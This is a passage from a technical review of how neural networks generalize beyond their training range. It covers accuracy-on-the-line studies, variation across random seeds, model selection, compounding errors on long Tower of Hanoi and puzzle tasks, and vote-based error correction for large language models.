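The objection is stronger when a theory changes after a failure. C-RASP missed the single lookup because it treats attention as an even average over earlier positions, so it cannot search for a particular symbol. But Huang and colleagues use an extended version in which programs can also refer to nearby positions, and this version can express some forms of the lookup. Whether the result counts against the theory therefore depends partly on which version is meant.

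A similar problem arises with parity when there is a limit on the number of 1s. This version has a C-RASP program, which checks whether the number of 1s is 0, or 2, or 4, and so on up to the limit. The theory therefore predicts success, yet Transformers fail even with a limit of 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, resolve the conflict by proving that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the program's length. The parity program gets longer in proportion to the limit, so the bound grows exponentially with the limit. The bound grows much more slowly for checking whether there are more than k 1s, which takes a single comparison.

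The revised theory makes a new prediction, that the second task should be far easier, and the experiments support it. For every k up to 64, Transformers scored at least 93.8% on inputs two to three times as long as those in training. For parity, though, the proof shows only that an enormous number of examples would be enough. A small number might also be enough, so the theory is consistent with the failure but doesn't predict it.

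## Does error inside the range predict error above it?

Two functions can match everywhere inside the training range and differ above it, so a low in-range error doesn't guarantee a low error above the range. In-range error could still be a good guide in practice. If the networks people train mostly keep their ranking when the test data change, a developer can pick the one with the lowest in-range error and expect good performance above the range too.

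### The case for yes

The main evidence comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They tested each model on new images from its training distribution and on images from a different distribution, then plotted one accuracy against the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, and 97.7% about 2.

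On these axes, the models usually fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Training images | Test images from a different distribution | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A remake of its test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another collection | 0.991 | 949 |
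| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

Accuracy on the new images was generally lower, but it was predictable from accuracy on the original images because the two were linearly related. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the same line.

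Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points, and the new distribution moves the centres of the clouds by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ, and adds a displacement in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on the old distribution should get about 82% on the new one, and a model with 99% should get about 95%.

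The experiments covered four kinds of shift: remade test sets, other collections with the same labels, artificial changes to images, and real-world changes such as a new year or a new camera. None is a split by complexity. The mathematical model also fits a split by length badly, because a random displacement in many dimensions barely changes the features that a classifier uses, whereas a correct sum depends on every extra digit.

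Even among images, accuracy inside the range sometimes predicted accuracy outside it poorly. Models with 95% in-range accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides of breast tissue from a hospital not included in training. With plain random noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

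### What later work did to the line

A line is most useful if a developer can find it without labelling the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, so does the rate at which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. But the developer still has to know that the shift is of the right kind. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, including this one, on 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts.

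Models that do better inside the range sometimes do worse outside it. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause it.

Another cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on the training distribution and misleads elsewhere. For example, a model might associate a disease with a mark that one hospital puts on its X-rays. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such shortcuts, and prove that the line disappears under those conditions. They also audited the leading datasets and found that most still show the line,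 which suggests that these datasets don't test the harmful kind of shift and that the line partly results from researchers' choice of tests. A length split is much more likely to expose a shortcut, because a network that has learned to stop after 22 actions does well until a case requires more.

Averages can also hide groups of cases where the relationship reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups on which models with higher in-range accuracy were less accurate. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A search like this will always find some groups by chance, but the cases within these groups also had content in common. In chest X-rays, for instance, models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest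 cavity, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

### Same in-range score, different results on COGS

On rule-based tasks, the networks often can't be ranked by in-range score because they all reach the maximum. Csordás and colleagues compared three versions of a Transformer that differ only in how they scale the word vectors and position vectors before adding them. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

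| Version | COGS, in range | COGS, generalization set | PCFG SET, in range | PCFG SET, productivity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors scaled up | 100 | 78 | 92 | 47 |
| No scaling | 100 | 62 | 97 | 63 |
| Position vectors scaled down | 100 | 80 | 96 | 65 |

In-range scores on COGS do not show the 18-point difference that appears on the generalization set. That set includes new combinations as well as deeper nesting, so it only partly tests extrapolation. On PCFG SET, the version that did worst in range also did worst on longer sequences, so the in-range score had some predictive value. However, in-range scores did not indicate that leaving out the scaling would help on one dataset and hurt on the other.

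The same problem had lowered the published COGS baseline of 35%. The original code used early stopping, which ends training when the score on a validation set stops improving. It checked in-range data every 500 steps and stopped after five checks without improvement. But accuracy on the generalization set kept rising long after the in-range score had levelled off. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping and changed nothing else, generalization accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, which showed that the baseline had understated how well the Transformer could generalize.

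Vasylenko and colleagues found that longer training can lower scores on long texts, so it doesn't always help. The in-range score doesn't show when to stop training or which runs had a lucky seed. With early stopping on, changing the seed in the COGS code from 1 to 2 reduced the final accuracy to 2.5%.

### Hundreds of runs of the same adder

A few runs can't show how much luck matters, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers of each size from 200 different seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answer backwards, with labels to match up the digits. One series had six layers and 1 to 12 attention heads, the units that compare symbols. The other had 1 to 12 layers with eight heads each.

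The smallest networks all failed on 40 digits. Starting at two heads in the first series and three layers in the second, the runs split into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As the networks grew, the share of runs in the high cluster and the accuracy of those runs both rose gradually. At some sizes, networks with the same design, data and settings learned to add well or badly depending only on the seed.

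Exact match could in principle create such clusters by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any one symbol of the answer, then averaged over all sums:

error(f) = average over sums x of [ maxᵢ loss on symbol i of the answer to x ]

This score changes smoothly as the network's probabilities change, and the runs still formed two clusters.

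The seed made no difference for one-layer networks on a related task, counting from one number to another. Zhao and colleagues trained them on sequences of up to 30 numbers, with 250 seeds for each width. All the networks were nearly perfect at length 30, and all failed at length 60. More runs would hardly help, because 250 failures out of 250 put the success rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. So when a network scores perfectly in range and then fails above it, a developer can't tell from a single run whether the design is too shallow or the seed was unlucky.

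Two rules for forming English questions are a natural example of a pair of functions like f and g. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Zhao and colleagues included only questions on which the rules agree in the training data, then tested the networks on questions where they differ. A network that follows either rule scores about 100% on the first kind of question. On the second kind, most of the six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The other training sentences affected how often networks learned each rule, but even with the most favourable mixture, some networks learned the wrong one.

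Training loss may not reveal the clusters either. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with 80 different seeds and continued its training. Training loss varied smoothly across runs, but accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions split into two groups. This shows that the clusters aren't confined to tiny networks trained on arithmetic, although the test did not measure extrapolation because the training data included similar questions.

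### One run, or the mean of three

Many extrapolation studies report one run or the average of three. If the outcomes form two clusters, readers can learn very little about the design from these numbers. For example, if each run either succeeds completely or fails completely, a design that succeeds in 63% of runs would still fail all three runs 5% of the time.

Comparisons between designs are just as unreliable. If design A succeeds in 30% of runs and design B in 50%, a study that trains each three times and compares the averages will rank B first 54% of the time, find a tie 28% of the time, and rank A first 17%.

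The same problem can create false trends. As Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer networks, average accuracy on the counting task at length 60 fell and then rose. The average among successful runs improved throughout, and the dip came from a change in how often runs succeeded. A study with one run per size could easily have reported that larger networks extrapolate worse, or that the ability to extrapolate appears suddenly at a certain size.

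A median can hide failed runs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image models to judge whether two objects are identical, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of objects. They chose the settings by in-range accuracy and reported the median of five seeds. The best design averaged 97.8% across the new kinds of objects, but one of its five runs did much worse. The runner-up had two bad runs, and a third would have pulled the median down to the level of the bad runs.

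These results also weaken any step from one network's missing rule to a verdict on its whole design.

### Recurrent networks that part ways outside the range

Researchers call a task underspecified when the training data and the in-range test don't determine which of several solutions a network will find. Two clusters of scores are a sign of this. In small networks, researchers can see the different solutions directly.

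In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained 400 small recurrent networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two pulses, Ready and Set, and must then produce a Go pulse. The delay between Set and Go must match the delay between Ready and Set, which ranged from 20 to 50 steps in training.

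The networks performed about equally well in training but solved the task in different ways. In one network, Ready started a countdown that led to Go, and Set moved the countdown to an earlier point. This works if Set arrives within 50 steps. With a longer delay, the countdown runs out and the network gives the Go pulse before receiving Set. Another network avoided this mistake because it moved to a separate group of states when Set arrived, but with long delays its state went round in a loop. Turner and colleagues sorted the 400 networks for this task and found that most belonged to four types, which were distinct algorithms rather than slight variations along a continuous range.

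The internal activity of these networks during ordinary trials partly predicted their type, so in-range data can contain information about extrapolation that in-range error does not. Results from larger networks are mixed. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared how networks with different random seeds responded internally to in-range data. Differences in these responses sometimes tracked differences in out-of-distribution accuracy, but on one set of networks no measure of these differences did better than chance. The method also compares each network with a reference, normally the network that does best on the new data, which requires testing on that data first.

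*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that some measures of how a network arranges images internally predict out-of-distribution (OOD) performance better than conventional in-range measures, which predict it only weakly. The paper tests OOD performance by training a new final layer on new classes of images and measuring how well the network's existing features work for those classes. This is quite different from testing the network on harder cases of the same task.

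### An extrapolation score as the predictor

If the in-range score predicts performance on new data poorly, a score from a different shift may predict it better. *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (Zhan, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested this on search engines. In the standard test sets it examined, more than half of the queries had the same purpose as a training query, or a similar one. For example, a test set included "what does it mean if your tsh is low", and the training data included "what does it mean if my tsh is low".

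They kept the test queries fixed and built two kinds of training set, one from queries similar to the test queries and one that excluded similar queries. They trained 24 models on each kind, then checked how closely the models' ranking by test score matched their ranking on search tasks from other fields. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

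| New task | Score after training on similar queries | Score after training without them |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 research | 0.537 | 0.841 |
| Questions answered from Wikipedia (NQ) | 0.791 | 0.935 |
| Duplicate questions on Stack Exchange | 0.577 | 0.902 |
| Finding counter-arguments | 0.612 | 0.504 |
| Evidence for climate claims | −0.515 | −0.352 |

The extrapolation score was clearly the better predictor on nine of the 14 tasks. On the other five, either the interpolation score did better or neither score was much use. Zhan and colleagues suggest that most of these five define a relevant result differently, which is plausible, although they offered this explanation after seeing the results. The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. With 14,000 training queries, a standard dense retrieval model scored higher than another model, ColBERT, on similar queries (0.617 to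 0.597) but lower on dissimilar ones (0.529 to 0.585).

Dissimilar queries aren't necessarily more complex, so the study doesn't show that a model's score on 20-digit sums predicts its score on 40-digit sums. It does support including some test queries that differ from the training data.

### The model-selection problem

Developers usually train many networks, with different settings, seeds and stopping points, and have to keep one. They need a score to choose by, and both obvious scores have a serious drawback.

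Choosing a network by its in-range score doesn't help when the networks are tied, and it can do worse than choosing at random. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) compares versions of a network on a numerical task whose OOD cases include larger values. The version with the lowest in-range error, 1.8, had the highest OOD error, 11,916. Another version had an in-range error of 12.7 and an OOD error of 8,471. Both failed badly outside the range, but selecting by in-range error would have picked the worse one. Teney and colleagues add that when in-range and OOD performance are inversely related, researchers who select by in-range score never see the models that do best OOD, so they can't discover the inverse relationship.

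Choosing networks by their score on the extrapolation set avoids this problem, but that set can then no longer serve as a test. Suppose a design extrapolates in 10% of runs. A developer who trains 20 networks and keeps the best on the long sums has an 88% chance of finding one that succeeds. The published score would look excellent, even though a single training run of the same design fails 90% of the time. The selected network may be good, but the developer has to confirm that on new long sums, and the paper should also report the design's success rate.

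*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) concludes that a training method is incomplete unless it specifies how to select models. The paper compares methods designed for new distributions on seven collections of datasets, using three selection rules. When everything was implemented carefully, ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. Some of the gains reported earlier for those methods may therefore have come from inconsistent comparisons, including differences in how researchers selected their models.

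Csordás and colleagues want new datasets to include a separate validation set for generalization that is easier than the final test, like the sums just above the cut-off in the procedure described earlier. Keysers and colleagues advise tuning on a random split, which still suits claims about unknown shifts. But if the aim is a working adder, there is no reason to ignore long sums that someone has already checked.

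The score on such a validation set should be accuracy, because loss can rise even as accuracy improves. Csordás and colleagues found this during training on one of the CFQ splits. The network's loss on the answers it still got wrong grew by more than its loss on the right ones fell.

### Where each answer holds

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups of models. Miller and colleagues included both weak and strong models, and over such a wide span, whatever makes a model better at recognising cats in one set of photographs usually helps with slightly different photographs too. Nearly all the networks that add, count or parse sentences score at the top of the in-range scale. Accuracy inside and outside the range can be strongly correlated over the whole scale but uncorrelated among the models at the top.

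Error inside the training range is a reasonable guide to error above it when the models' in-range errors still differ clearly, the answer depends on similar things in the new cases and the old ones, and someone has confirmed the trend on labelled data from a similar shift. A high in-range error is more informative than a low one, since a network that can't add short numbers is unlikely to add long ones correctly.

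Once all the candidates are nearly perfect in range, a larger in-range test set won't help much to distinguish them, but a few long cases may. If the runs fall into two well-separated clusters, the developer can tell them apart without a precise score. A network that gets 20% of 40-digit sums right has about a one in ten million chance of getting ten out of ten, and one that gets half of them right has about a one in a thousand chance.

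## Do long cases fail because the rule is missing or because small errors add up?

A network that fails on long sums may lack a rule that works at that length, or it may have the right rule but make occasional mistakes, which are more likely to occur in a longer sum. A low score on long cases doesn't show which explanation is correct, but they predict different patterns of failure.

### How fast small errors add up

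Suppose a task takes n steps and a network gets each step right with probability p. If its errors are independent and it never corrects one, the chance that it gets the whole task right is

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call the number of steps at which success falls to one half the horizon length. It is 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step, 693 with 99.9%, and 6,931 with 99.99%. An improvement that is barely visible on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

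In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would do as follows:

| Disks | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Chance of a perfect solution | 97% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

This looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although the solver follows the same rule with the same accuracy throughout. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. Utsho and colleagues define "reasoning collapse" as the steepest drop, and by that definition this imaginary solver collapses between 9 and 10 disks. They give the same formula for this puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with their view that an abrupt fall indicates pattern matching.

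The formula can also rule out small errors as the cause. On gSCAN, accuracy fell to 1.7% at 17 actions, two above the cut-off. Even if accuracy was only 60% at the cut-off of 15, independent errors would have reduced it only to about 56% at 17.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, took the question to large reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles:

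- Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a line with one empty cell. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The experiments tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, with and without reasoning, and added OpenAI's o3-mini for some comparisons. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move.

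On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Claude's reasoning version solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. They mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

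The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the size at which accuracy reached zero, even though they were mostly far below their output limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini. A constant error rate doesn't predict this, since a model that only makes occasional errors should keep writing more as the puzzle grows.

In a further test, the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. The algorithm should have helped if the models had failed only because they couldn't find a method, so the result suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps. One could object that a model that can't follow a written procedure doesn't have the rule in any useful sense. The Checker Jumping half of the test is also weaker evidence, because the algorithm for that puzzle tries moves and backtracks when it gets stuck,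 so the model still had to search for the solution.

### The dispute over the puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, argues that the experiments measured limits of the test. The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of this short comment.

Critics correctly objected that the River Crossing tests included puzzles with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version and replied that the models had already failed at three pairs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then gave a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only solvable puzzles. With a boat for four, it reliably got 100 pairs across, which can take 200 moves. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle with very few valid solutions.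 The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of this puzzle's complexity, and a long answer alone did not make the model fail.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi requires too much output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before that, but suggests that they cut their answers short to limit their length. One model's output included the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

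Shojaee and colleagues answered by looking at the first wrong move, which typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10. This is a good reply to the point about output limits, because a model that merely stops early doesn't make an illegal move first. But small errors could still explain the result, since a solver that slips once in 100 moves will make its first mistake around move 100 on average, however long the puzzle is. A better argument against a constant slip rate is that Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

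The revised paper also reports a test at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at 8 disks. This shows that random choice was not the main cause, but a network can also make the same small errors on every run. With normal sampling, R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with 8 disks and none with 9. If errors were independent, a success rate of 18.2% at 8 disks (255 moves) would fall to about 3% at 9 disks (511 moves). At that rate, 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time, so independent errors could explain the drop to zero.

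Two later experiments reduced the burden on the model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around 8 disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a program keep track of the disks and block illegal moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 then failed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution. They often got stuck repeating a loop of legal moves, which looks more like the lack of a workable plan than a slip. This experiment had only one run per setting, so the exact number of disks at which each model failed is uncertain.

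Lawsen's own experiment suggests the opposite. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could evidently state the rule, but since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, this doesn't show that they could work the rule out or apply it move by move.

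### Supplying both the plan and the knowledge

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words to look up), so only the number of steps changed.

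Seven open models had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, it would have completed 15 turns without a mistake 86% of the time. The models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but they began to fail when they had to carry a total forward.

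Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on, likely because the history grew longer and because it contained the model's own mistakes.

To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from the history's length. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors also contribute to the loss.

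Both effects appeared. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so greater size largely removed the first effect. It did not remove the second, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that self-conditioning occurs because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

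Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their later training rewarded correct answers rather than likely ones. Another is that the history left out their earlier reasoning, so they worked through each turn from scratch. A separate test gives some support to the second reason, because a model without reasoning also stayed accurate for more turns when it saw only the most recent ones. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped much less reliably.

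Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the large models they tried got beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's about one in 540.

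These experiments show that a model can fail on long tasks even when it doesn't have to work out a plan. It is less certain whether the puzzle failures had the same cause. Sinha and colleagues say the models in the Apple study followed the right plan for many moves before they went wrong. This is true of the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing the first wrong move could come as early as move 4.

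### Errors that build up inside the model

The formula pⁿ treats every step as a separate chance to fail. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this formula fits real scores badly and proposed another. In their account, a Transformer's attention is slightly inaccurate, so every symbol in a long input adds a little to the total error. Tasks such as arithmetic use the same few symbols repeatedly, so these errors tend to be in the same direction. The model writes a wrong symbol once the total passes a threshold.

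Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, is a noise rate, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong symbols that compete with the right one. If q is 2, the formula for a task of length c reduces to

P(success) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares the two formulas when both give 50% at length 100.

| Length | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
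| Errors that build up, q = 2 | over 99.9% | 94% | 50% | 16% | 4% |

The second curve stays near 100% for longer and then falls faster, so it looks even more like a collapse. If a model solves 97% of 5-disk puzzles and length is measured in moves, independent errors would lower its success rate to 78% with 8 disks, while errors that build up would lower it to 5%. The 5% figure is much closer to what Shojaee and colleagues saw in Claude.

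Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The formula fitted most of the results very well, deviated from some, and failed completely in one case. They offer this formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The fit is only indirect evidence for the mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can follow many kinds of decline. A version that assumes the inaccuracies are unrelated fits about as well, although its values of q are harder to interpret.

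### A million moves without an error

If small errors are the problem, correcting them at every step should let a model solve long cases. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each call gave the model the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return only the next move and the new position.

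The system called the model repeatedly at each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were often signs of confused reasoning. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, a system that took a single answer per step would have practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of a fully correct solution to 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

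The researchers' earlier measurements are more informative about the models. They gave several models correct positions from puzzles of different sizes and asked for the next step. Error rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew. One of the most accurate models was o3-mini, whose long solutions had collapsed in the Apple study. Given the strategy and a correct position, it could still find the next step in a much larger puzzle.

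The success also depended on work done outside the model. People chose the strategy and divided the task into steps, so no single call was a long case. A program passed the position from each step to the next and counted the votes. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could find the strategy or sustain a long solution by itself.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a wrong answer is more common, requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. With p = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time.

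Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that errors in Checker Jumping were concentrated in a few steps. They supplied the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for one step per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. In Checker Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most steps, but above 50% on a few when there were 12 or more checkers of each colour.

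The main fault in Checker Jumping was miscopying the board. The model usually chose the right move, then left one checker out of a long row of the same colour when it wrote down the new position. GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker instead. This fits the trouble Transformers have copying repeated symbols. Such errors are too regular to be random slips, but they don't show that the model lacks the rule for choosing moves. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that giving each checker its own number might prevent these errors.

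The LEAD method gives the model a chance to recover. When the first votes on a step disagree, the system asks for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the one before. It rejects any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then counts the votes for the disputed step. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 16% of runs with ordinary voting and 56% with LEAD. GPT-5.2 solved it in 80% of runs with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves. LEAD uses more tokens than ordinary voting. With 13 of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

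GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour shows why this works. The model got that step right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two moves earlier. It could therefore produce the correct move, and its failure depended on where it started. The hard steps also differed from model to model, which suggests that they are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

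GPT-5.2 is among the newest models in these experiments, and it ran at a low reasoning setting. Models differed widely in Sinha and colleagues' test, so these lengths may not be limits for later models.

### Measurements that separate the two explanations

**Step accuracy from a correct state.** The tester starts the model at many points in a long case, each time with a correct position and an error-free history, and scores only the next step. If accuracy stays high as the cases grow, the model can apply the rule at that size, and the failure must come from carrying out many steps in sequence. If accuracy is already low, small errors are not the main problem. When the prompt includes the strategy, as in Meyerson and colleagues' test, this measures only the ability to carry out steps. Without the strategy, the model must also work out what to do.

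The tester can predict how often the model should complete a whole case by multiplying these step accuracies together. This is better than raising their average to the power of the number of steps (pⁿ). A model with an average accuracy of 99% over 195 steps would complete 14% of cases if its errors were spread evenly across the steps, but less than 0.1% if the same errors all fell on two steps that it nearly always got wrong.

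If the real success rate is close to the prediction, separate errors are enough to explain the failures. A much lower rate means that the model becomes less accurate as it goes on, and repeating the test with its earlier errors corrected can show whether those errors are responsible. A higher rate would suggest that the model repairs some of its errors.

Random slips should fall in different places when the model repeats the same case, while a missing rule should produce the same mistake on every case that needs it. But a regular mistake can also come from a narrower fault, such as miscounting a row of checkers, so the tester has to read the model's output. When a model adds numbers, for example, a wrong carry and a skipped digit position are different faults.

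The right fix also depends on the kind of error. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi were mostly wrong choices of move, while its mistakes in Checker Jumping were mostly wrong descriptions of the board. If the models that Su and colleagues tested had the same weakness in the Tower of Hanoi, a program that kept track of the disks would not have helped them much, because they could still have chosen the wrong move.

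## Are the held-out cases really outside what the network has seen?

Both explanations of failure on long cases depend on those cases being new to the network. In a weak sense, almost any test case is new. There are about 10³⁰ pairs of 15-digit numbers, so a random 15-digit or 20-digit sum is almost certainly absent from the training data. An extrapolation test needs a stronger kind of novelty, which is hard to define.

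### The convex hull

A common definition is geometric. It treats each case as a list of numbers, and so as a point in space. The convex hull of the training points x₁ to x_N contains every weighted average of them:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

A prediction inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it as extrapolation. If each case is a single number, such as a length, the hull runs from the smallest training value to the largest, so the definition agrees with the cut-off. With two numbers per case, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Webb and colleagues could sensibly grade their visual analogies by distance from the hull because their objects vary in only four properties.

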